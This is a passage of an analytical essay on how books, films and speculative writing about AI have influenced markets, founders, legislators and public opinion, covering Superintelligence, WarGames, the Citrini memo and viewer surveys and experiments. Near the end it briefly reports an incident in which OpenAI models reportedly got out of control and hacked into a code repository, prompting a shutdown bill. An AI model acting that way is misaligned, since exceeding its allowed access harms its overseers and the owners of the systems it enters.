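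1. AI agents let companies write their own software, so software firms lose customers, dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Some of those firms can't repay their loans. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, defaults on $5 billion that lenders advanced in the belief that its subscribers would keep paying.
3. The lenders had raised much of their money through life insurers they own, so the losses reach ordinary people's savings. The insurers had passed risks to related companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, and nobody can work out who bears the loss.
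4. Highly paid people who have lost their jobs struggle with their mortgages, which threatens a market worth $13 trillion.

Van Geelen and Shah write that the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start, whereas the ones in their story were good until the borrowers' jobs disappeared. They describe the cycle of layoffs as having "no natural brake". In their example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled although its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so a weak economy gives it more reason to buy AI. The mechanism closely resembles the one in *Rise of the Robots*, with a debt crisis added.

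Share prices fell the next day. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, attribute the fall to the essay and report losses among delivery, payment and software companies, and IBM's worst share-price drop in 25 years. Suresh (2026), in *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI*, reports that Burry shared the essay with the comment "And you think I'm bearish".

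But shares also fell for other reasons that day. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell just over 1%, mentions uncertainty about American tariffs, and attributes IBM's 13% loss to new features in an Anthropic programming tool. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) describes the drop as one of several in technology shares after Anthropic released another set of tools on 30 January. The falls in delivery and payment companies' shares are better evidence of the essay's influence, because Van Geelen and Shah had described how AI shoppers would ruin DoorDash and avoid card fees, and a new programming tool gave investors no obvious reason to sell those shares. It's reasonable to believe the essay moved some prices that day, but it probably had little to do with IBM's fall.

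Economists were mostly unimpressed. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, said the scenario made little sense. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a detailed reply by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He also noted, as van Geelen and Shah had not, that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until people became cheaper than machines for some tasks.

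Flight's main objection is that the money a company saves on wages becomes somebody else's income. The company in the essay's example cuts $30 million from wages, pays half of it to AI suppliers and keeps the other half. Demand collapses only if the people who receive that money hardly spend or invest any of it. This is a strong argument against an endless downward spiral, but it doesn't show that workers would be fine. Lichtenberg also reports a more moderate possibility, the "Engels' pause", in which workers can lose out for decades without a crash. It is named after a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

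The essay's form is not evidence for or against the crisis it describes. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, by Bloch, uses the same premise and the same memo from the future to describe a boom. Pearl (2026), who has published a book of such scenarios, explains in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that their writers choose an ending and work backwards to the steps that lead to it. He told his own readers not to treat his scenarios as predictions, but some still asked him for advice. Van Geelen and Shah gave a similar warning in their first paragraphs. According to Askwho Casts AI, they end by returning the reader to February 2026, with time left to prepare.

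By late 2026 events had not followed van Geelen and Shah's story. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on American jobs. Share prices did fall sharply in November, when the Nasdaq index lost 10% in a week and its companies lost over $4 trillion. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, blames expensive borrowing, with some of the industry's debt held off its balance sheets. Interest rates on ten-year government bonds were near 5%, while in the memo they fall towards 3.2% as unemployed people stop spending. Investors worried about whether AI companies could pay for their data centres, which is much closer to Doctorow's warning than to the memo's.

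## How books and films have reached people in power

Investors who read Citrini's memo on a Sunday could sell shares the next day. Officials and donors usually take months or years to act on a book or film, and by then many other things have influenced them too. But historians can sometimes use their emails, speeches and testimony to trace a work's influence on a decision. The record is unusually long for *Superintelligence*.

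### The reach of *Superintelligence*

Most of the figures come from Oxford, Bostrom's own university. Every few years, British universities submit case studies of how their research has affected the world, and public funding bodies use the results to allocate money. In its 2021 submission, *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, Oxford credits the book with more than 250,000 sales, translation into 31 languages and an online audience of over 7 million people.

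Oxford wrote this document to claim impact, and the last figure is less reliable than it sounds. It seems to count views of a single TED talk that Bostrom gave in March 2015, which had 7 million by October 2020 (4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube). Some people will have watched twice or stopped after a minute, and none of them had to read the book. Oxford also says that dozens of people publicly credited the book with changing their view of AI risk, including one who wanted to change fields and work on controlling AI. That is a tiny fraction of the book's buyers, though most readers never post about what they read.

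The most influential readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* included Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. All three recommended the book, Altman in the year he co-founded OpenAI.

### A film review and a tweet

In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article with Stuart Russell for The Independent, headlined *Stephen Hawking*. They began with the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake. They said humanity was treating AI as if aliens had sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, and we had replied that we'd leave the lights on.

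Russell describes in *Human Compatible* how the film came into it. A radio station wanted to interview him about *Transcendence*, so he went to see it, and watched activists shoot an AI professor from his own university. The article was partly a review. But its best-known sentence, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, came from a talk he had given in London in 2013. So the film gave the four scientists an occasion and a newspaper a reason to print them, while Russell, at least, already held the view. They also had real progress to point to, including self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

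Hawking first put his name to the warning before anyone could buy Bostrom's book, though later accounts tend to put the book first. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, wrote that Hawking had "echoed" the book's warning, and Hawking did repeat it later. Bostrom may still have influenced him by another route, since the article Hawking signed lists Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute among the few places doing serious research on the problem.

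In August 2014, Musk told his Twitter followers that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that he had already been worried about AI for two years. In 2012, over lunch at Musk's rocket factory, Demis Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines belonged on his list of threats to humanity, next to asteroids and world war. Musk soon invested $5 million in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, to keep an eye on it, and at the end of 2013 he tried to stop Google from buying it.

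Musk's most famous argument about AI is harder to date. At a birthday party in Napa Valley, he and Google's co-founder Larry Page quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and Page accused him of being biased towards his own species. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. New York Times reporting carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), which drew on accounts from two guests, dates it to 2015, after the book. Musk could have been repeating Bostrom's arguments only if the later date is right. Still, his attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google suggests that he found arguments in the book for a fear he already had.

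### How newspapers described the argument

Musk's endorsement brought the book publicity, but it drew attention away from Bostrom's argument and towards Musk. Brundage complained in 2015 that the media were full of mischaracterisations of Bostrom and the people who endorsed him. His two examples, from Business Insider and the technology site Gigaom, both had Musk in the headline, and the Business Insider headline promised seven reasons why he was wrong to fear killer robots. Such columns listed things that AI could not yet do, which did not answer Bostrom's case for starting research early. The columnists were responding to Musk's tweet, which was too short to include the book's hedges and timescales.

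Brundage names only two articles and did not count the accurate ones, so his finding is an informed reader's impression. He also admired the book and later worked at Bostrom's institute. Khatchadourian, who had no such tie, had much the same impression. He wrote that both sides came across as caricatures because they argued on blogs and in the popular press instead of in academic journals, with headlines that predicted either doom or a reprieve from it.

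Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". But when Khatchadourian pressed him, he said that much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about timescales, and that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. People who read only the headlines would have missed how much the two men agreed.

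### The open letter and Musk's grants

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people worried about existential risk. Bostrom spoke there, and many prominent researchers signed the resulting open letter, which called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave $10 million for AI safety research. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it went towards a centre led by Bostrom, and Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute helped judge the applications.

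The documents provide fairly specific evidence that a book influenced Musk's research funding. He praised the book in August and paid for research on its subject the following January, and some of the money went to its author. But Musk was already alarmed and already rich, so he might have paid for such research anyway. In that case, the book mainly affected who received the money.

The researchers' signatures are harder to explain, because AI itself had changed. At an earlier meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2009, AI scientists had discussed similar worries and come away sceptical. Between the two meetings, deep learning, a way of training large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, suddenly began to work. By 2015 Google's system had an error rate of 4.8% on a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, compared with about 5% for people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio,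 a scientist at MIT, predicted that computers would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of a picture, but a month later Google announced a program that wrote captions.

Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they had not expected. That surprise gave researchers a good reason to sign the letter even if they had read no philosophy. The book and the breakthroughs probably helped each other, since a warning about intelligent machines sounds less odd when machines have just become noticeably more intelligent. Khatchadourian suggests that this may be why the book "struck a nerve". Because the book and the breakthroughs also came at the same time, their effects are almost impossible to separate.

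The new interest did not always match Bostrom's priorities either. Most researchers who took up the ethics of AI worked on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked him about this, Bostrom was dismayed and said he feared that such work would displace concern about the longer term.

### OpenAI

The best evidence that *Superintelligence* reached OpenAI's founders is Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* dates to 2015. Altman calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and *Superintelligence* the best thing he has seen on the topic. He also accurately restates the book's central point that a machine doesn't have to be evil, like the ones in science fiction, to wipe people out. It could do so while pursuing some other goal, he writes,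 much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had concluded it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project, owned by a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

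The lawsuit between the two men later made many of these messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. The published emails from May 2015 to September 2016 never mention Bostrom or his book. They are mostly about recruiting and pay, with Google's DeepMind as the constant rival. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. A commenter on another copy of the archive says that both men had read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015, but gives no source. The lack of any mention in the emails is weak evidence that the book didn't influence them, because people rarely cite their reading when they negotiate salaries and the lawyers released only a selection.

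Musk had tried the government first. In May 2015 he met privately with President Obama, explained the danger and suggested regulation. Isaacson quotes Musk as saying that Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it. Musk described the meeting again in court in 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If his account is right, a warning can persuade a president without leading him to act.

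At the 2026 trial, Musk gave a much simpler account of how OpenAI began, testifying that it exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also told the jury he wanted a *Star Trek* outcome and not a *Terminator* one. Films gave him a quick way to explain his fears to the nine jurors, but that doesn't mean he got the fears from films. He was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion, on the grounds that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so he had a strong reason to describe its founding as an act of conscience. OpenAI's lawyers said he was bitter about losing a power struggle.

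If *Superintelligence* did help to create OpenAI, the founders accepted its warning but not its advice. Bostrom wanted people to work out how to control a superintelligence before building one, and wanted the projects building it to cooperate. Altman and Musk started a competitor and planned to spread the technology widely. In an interview at the launch, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, argued against the plan, and somebody sent the post to Musk. Ilya Sutskever summarised the objection for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of computers. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied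 "Yup". The post's role in OpenAI's early discussions is therefore better documented than the book's, although Alexander wrote it after the founders had announced their plan.

### Committees and philanthropists

Oxford also claims in its submission that Bostrom's research changed government policy, and gives three British examples. A House of Commons committee recommended a permanent commission on AI after hearing from Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of Bostrom's colleagues. Bostrom testified in October 2017 to a House of Lords committee, which later recommended more money for doctoral students in AI and said applicants for research grants should show they had thought about misuse. A cross-party group of MPs quoted another colleague, Allan Dafoe, as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue.

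None of this has much to do with *Superintelligence*. The members of parliament were responding to witnesses, and many people with no interest in superintelligence also wanted more doctoral students. The book may have helped indirectly, by making the institute famous enough for committees to invite its staff. Oxford also lists talks at DeepMind, the Bank of England and a conference in China, but these invitations show only that the hosts were willing to listen.

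The evidence about donors is much stronger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed about $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020. It recommended *Superintelligence* in its published reasoning, and in 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that the book was one of several things that had persuaded him the risk was important. This is about as strong as evidence from a case history gets, because Karnofsky controlled the money and gave his reasons in public soon after changing his mind. Open Philanthropy also told Oxford in an email that Bostrom's institute was an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner", though this is praise from one of the institute's own funders.

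Books can also discourage donors, as MacAskill found with a rich person who had decided that AI safety meant an impossible worldwide ban.

Sometimes a reader becomes an official much later. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, the investor Ian Hogarth explains that he finished the book on a flight to the United States and put his notes online for friends. In 2023 the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. The notes show that he had read the book, but by 2023 he had also invested in AI companies and spent years co-writing an annual report on the field, and ChatGPT had drawn the whole government's attention to AI.

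### Two presidents and two films

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from a real war and nearly launches America's missiles. President Reagan saw the film at Camp David on the weekend it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016).

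1. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and some members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, whether such a thing could really happen.
2. Vessey looked into it, and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.
3. Officials spent more than a year reviewing the security of government computers.
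4. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting them.

The first step is well supported, because Lou Cannon, a reporter who followed Reagan for decades, also described him retelling the plot to members of Congress. The main source for the link between his question and the directive is Kaplan, who published his account more than thirty years later. The government also had other reasons to act. President Carter had issued a directive on protecting government communications in 1977, and in the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Reagan's question probably hurried the review and gave it a president's backing, but whether it caused the review is less clear.

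The film's two writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning the Pentagon about networked computers since 1967, and he told them their plot was plausible. His warning first reached the president through their film, sixteen years after he began giving it. Reagan and his officials worried about the teenager who got into the computer, but NSDD-145 does not address the machine that misunderstood what it was doing, which is the part of the story closest to Bostrom and Russell's concerns. Three years after the directive, Congress took responsibility for civilian computers away from the NSA.

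Reagan was unusually open to influence from films. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary about how much it had depressed him.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed a long executive order on AI, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the two of them had watched the film at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden wasn't already concerned about AI, the film had given him plenty more to worry about. Headlines soon suggested that Tom Cruise, the film's star, had inspired the order.

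Reed's remark doesn't go that far, because it allows that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film. In May 2023 Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies, and in June he met critics and researchers in San Francisco. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard how well AI could copy a voice. The film opened in July, and nine days later the White House announced safety promises from seven companies and said it was already preparing an executive order. The order required developers of the largest models to share their test results with the government. It also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, which are unrelated to the Entity. At most the film made Biden somewhat keener on a policy that his staff were already writing. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

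### A bestseller in Congress

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a clearer link to proposed legislation. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it to his colleagues. His bill would fund research and a programme at the government's standards institute to detect and prevent AI systems that develop self-awareness, ambition or goals of their own. According to the Office of Brad Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the book's title sums up the risk, and its co-author Nate Soares advised on the bill.

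That is direct documentary evidence from the office that wrote the bill. But Sherman was already convinced of the danger eighteen years before the book came out. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he updated in 2013, Sherman (2007) called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". The book gave him a bestseller to point to, a title that fits into a sentence and an expert to consult.

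Like OpenAI's founders, Sherman accepted the problem but proposed a different remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere. Sherman's office describes any future pause as unlikely and asks for "a few million" dollars for research. Sherman's version of the problem also differs slightly, since it involves a machine becoming self-aware, which the book's argument doesn't require.

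In June 2026 Sherman asked for even less. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), apparently intended for the annual defence bill, repeats the list of self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation but provides no funding and creates no programme. It is a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion that the government should work with AI companies on the problem, and it would not be binding even if it passed.

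A month later two other members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) explains that they were reacting to an incident in which OpenAI's models, by the company's own admission, got out of control and hacked into a major store of computer code. The bill shows that politicians will propose strong powers over AI without a book to prompt them, though someone who has read about runaway machines may take such an incident more seriously.

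Case histories like the Sherman and *WarGames* stories can show that an official came across a work, talked about it and then acted, with dated records for most or all of those steps. That makes influence plausible, and sometimes likely. The records can't show what the official would have done without the work, and nearly every case here has another strong candidate cause, whether deep learning, Google, the Milwaukee hackers or ChatGPT. The choice of cases also makes books and films look more influential than they are. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and hardly anyone has written about the ones that didn't lead him to change anything.

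## Surveys that compare science fiction viewers with other people

Most people who watch films about dangerous AI never do anything that puts their views on record, such as founding a company or signing a directive, so researchers can find out what they think only by asking them. Several surveys have found that the keenest viewers like AI more than other people do, although they should be the most hostile to it if the films frightened people.

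In March 2020 the National Opinion Research Center surveyed a representative sample of about 1,900 American adults for a team at the University of Delaware. The university's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers thought people should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do society more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

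AI characters in films are villains only about half the time, so science fiction is less hostile to AI than its reputation suggests. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 which images they associated with AI on screen. The most common choice was helpful robots (647 people), followed by killer robots (527). This mixture may be why science fiction fans aren't more afraid of AI than other people, but it hardly explains why they would be more enthusiastic about it.

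### Comparing like with like

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, surveyed 287 people in 2010. They recruited 132 at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, part of an event where the audience dresses up and the organisers keep the film's title secret, and the rest online. Participants ticked which of 12 robot films they had seen and answered 11 questions measuring negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, which means film-watching statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes (the correlation squared).

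Taken individually, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* had a detectable link with attitudes, and all three have likeable robots. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001* were no more or less negative than people who hadn't. Riek and colleagues did not adjust for age, sex or education, and they pointed out that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

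Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, tested that suspicion with the Delaware data. They combined answers to three questions, on developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI, into a scale of support from 0 to 4. They adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, politics and religious attendance. They also adjusted for how much television people watched, how far they deferred to scientists, how much they relied on technology, and how often they followed news about technology or talked about it. After these adjustments, each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support, too little to distinguish from no difference.

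The 12-point gap in the raw figures therefore probably reflects other differences between viewers and non-viewers. People who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were also 12 points more likely to favour developing AI (63% against 51%), so support may depend more on liking gadgets than on liking films.

However, adjusting for so many factors can hide a real effect. Suppose a teenager becomes a fan of *Star Trek* and, because of it, starts reading about technology and buying gadgets. Her enthusiasm for AI would come partly from the series, but the adjusted results would count it as an effect of the reading and the gadgets.

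Brewer and colleagues also looked for change over time by questioning 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Support for AI had not grown more among people who watched a lot of science fiction in March than among others. It had grown about 0.3 points more among people who followed technology news almost every day than among those who rarely followed it. This is fairly good evidence against a quick effect of science fiction, but someone who had watched it for thirty years may have changed their mind long before 2020. The researchers found no link between support for AI and learning about technology from either documentaries or podcasts.

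Some groups of fans differed from the average. Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who often watched science fiction had a predicted score of 2.89 in the autumn, compared with 2.30 for those who didn't watch it. But fans who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues scored 1.77, while fans who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the friendly machines in films seem more believable, and that the frightening ones make better conversation. Both explanations are guesses, and including these combinations in the analysis explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

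### Surveys with different answers

Some surveys have found that viewers are more worried. Pintér describes a 2015 national survey in which Americans who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, and another survey in which fans were more opposed to killer robots. The 2015 correlation, based on 1,541 people, was statistically detectable but tiny, at 0.06. The viewing question also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so the correlation may reflect a taste for being scared as much as an interest in robots. The survey also measured fear, whereas Brewer and colleagues measured support, and a person can want AI research to continue while finding it frightening.

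Watching science fiction has a clearer link with support for technologies that nobody has built. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, or making other planets habitable. The series *Black Mirror* has shown mind uploading both as a happy afterlife and as a way to torture people. On scales from 0 to 4, each step up in science fiction viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for overall viewing, science news, age, sex, race, education, income, politics and religion. Following science news had a stronger link with support, at about 0.4 points for each technology.

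These people were not giving their opinion of AI in general. The two large American surveys that measured that opinion, by Brewer's team and Nader's, both date from spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Pintér's review, which covers research published up to 2025, includes no later national survey comparing viewers' support for AI with other people's, so nobody knows whether the 2020 gap still exists.

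Science fiction's influence on how people view AI may well have shrunk, because people can now judge AI by using it. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pintér, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering, half conducted in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. In the first round, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri and relied on films to picture the future. Those in the second round had used ChatGPT and similar programs, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. After using these programs, some students thought the films looked exaggerated, while others found them more believable because a program could already talk so fluently.

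### What people say influenced them

Researchers who ask people directly whether science fiction influenced them get much larger numbers. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPING MACHINES IN OUR IMAGE*, surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5% named science fiction films as a primary influence on their view of AI. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 121 people a similar question in early 2023, and 113 reported at least a slight influence, though only 16 called it extreme. In Budapest, 52 of the 60 students said science fiction had influenced them.

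A "yes" to this question doesn't show which way the influence went, because someone whom films made enthusiastic about AI would give the same answer as someone whom they terrified. In the survey by Santos and colleagues, 93% of people reported some influence, but 59% expected AI to affect their own lives for the better and 27% for the worse. The students in Jammu were hopeful about AI in healthcare and worried about losing control of the technology.

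The question also reminds people of films they might not have thought about otherwise. When Brewer's team asked Americans what first came to mind about AI, without suggesting answers, 11% mentioned science fiction. The difference between 11% and 93% is partly due to the samples. Santos and colleagues recruited first on Reddit, including forums for fans of science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts, and a third of their participants had doctorates. Even in a perfect sample, people often couldn't tell what had changed their minds.

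Denials of influence are no more reliable. Eight of the Budapest students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves during the interview. Mentioning a film doesn't prove influence either, since someone who thinks *The Terminator* is nonsense can still use it as shorthand. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." That could be true, because people who never watch the film can pick up its plot from jokes and memes.

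Nader and colleagues' results provide a rough check on such reports. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, although that is the most obvious idea to pick up there. They were somewhat more likely to think AI could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

### Why viewers might be more favourable

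The best-supported explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction. This would explain why the gap in the Delaware data disappeared once Brewer and colleagues compared similar people, and why viewers showed no extra change by the autumn. It could also explain the 2024 results. The researchers adjusted for interest in science news, but a general taste for futuristic ideas could lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to approve of terraforming.

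Another possibility is that even dark stories make a technology desirable by making it vivid. The media scholar David Kirby argues that films can create demand for inventions by showing them at work, and cites *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that made people enthusiastic about virtual reality. The 2024 survey provides some support, since few people have any source of ideas about mind uploading other than stories. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction were also more supportive of terraforming, though not of mind uploading. But the researchers gave an immersion score of zero to everyone who rarely or never watched science fiction, so the score partly reflects whether people watch it at all.

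Other evidence counts against the idea that frightening robots are attractive. In Riek and colleagues' study, people who had seen *The Terminator* were no friendlier to robots than people who hadn't. In Vicsek and Pinter's 60 interviews in Budapest, dark films made disasters easy to imagine without making the technology appealing. Asked to describe a very bad future, one student just answered "Like the Matrix!", and others described machine dictatorships or wars against robots. Their good futures were mostly vague or close to the present, with robots cooking and washing up. The students made only a few references to hopeful science fiction, from *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. But only 15 of them liked the genre, so the interviews are better evidence of how its plots spread than of what its fans think.

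Viewers may also know that films aren't forecasts. Only two of the Budapest students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically put its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because the films seemed unfairly negative. The Delaware data are consistent with this. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention a film when asked about AI, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control. People who mentioned a film were no more opposed to AI than people who didn't.

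Knowing the difference between fiction and fact can explain why fans aren't more hostile to AI, but not why they would be more favourable, except for the few who react against the films. Nader and colleagues' results also fit this explanation poorly. Among those who took a side, 83% of people who found film portrayals of AI realistic were optimistic about its future, compared with 64% of people who found them unrealistic. If disbelief kept viewers calm, the first group should have been less optimistic than the second. The first group was slightly more likely to think AI could take over the world (24% against 19%), but less likely to think it could replace human jobs (54% against 69%).

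These comparisons do not control for age, sex or education, although younger people, men and better-educated people were more optimistic in general. "Realistic" can also mean very different things. More than half of the participants called *Her* realistic, but only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films, so many people who consider on-screen AI realistic may be thinking of Samantha, the AI in *Her*.

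### Results from other countries

Researchers outside the United States have mostly asked about things other than how much people watch. Pintér describes a large British survey on eight common hopes and fears about AI, of which only two, immortality and a life without work, excited people more than they worried them. In an Italian survey, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people, and the researchers partly blamed *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. But birth year is a poor measure of what someone has watched. Young Americans grew up with the same titles, yet they were more optimistic than older Americans in Nader and colleagues' survey.

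In British research with 20 focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, people often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke or a quick way to make a point they already believed. Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people shared references for discussing AI and robots, and that its effect on their opinions depends on what news they follow, whom they talk to and where they grew up. He found few experiments and no long-term studies of viewers, so cultivation theory's predictions about science fiction and AI remain almost untested.

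## Controlled experiments with films, articles and messages

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens the surveys of science fiction fans, but few researchers have shown people a whole film. Most experiments on AI risk use headlines, articles or single sentences, which people will read for a small payment.

### Two experiments with whole films

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both films are science fiction and have the same audience rating, but the second film's plot doesn't involve robots.

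Afterwards the students used five-point scales to rate how clear an idea they had of what a humanlike robot could do for old people, and how willing they would be to use one. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* rated their idea a full point clearer. They were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot, with a margin of error of about half a point. Two weeks later the differences were almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.12.

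Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own principles better, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an effect of about 0.30 points. But only the first link comes from the random assignment. The other two could have appeared because some students already liked robots. And if the 0.30 is real, the film must also have reduced willingness in some other way, since its total effect was only 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it.

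The results don't support the theory of narrative transportation either, because the film did not affect the most absorbed students more than the others. But this is a weak test because there were so few students. The robot in *Robot and Frank* is also likeable, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a worse effect on opinions.

The best experimental evidence that a popular film can shift political opinions is about health insurance. For their paper *Moving Pictures?*, Adkins and Castle of the University of Notre Dame recruited 268 students in early 2011 and told them they were helping with a study of film ratings. They randomly assigned each student to watch one of three films from the 1990s. In *The Rainmaker*, a greedy insurance company refuses to pay for a young man's bone marrow transplant. In *As Good as It Gets*, a romantic comedy, a waitress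 has trouble getting her insurance to cover her son's treatment. The third film, *That Thing You Do!*, is about a rock band and served as the control.

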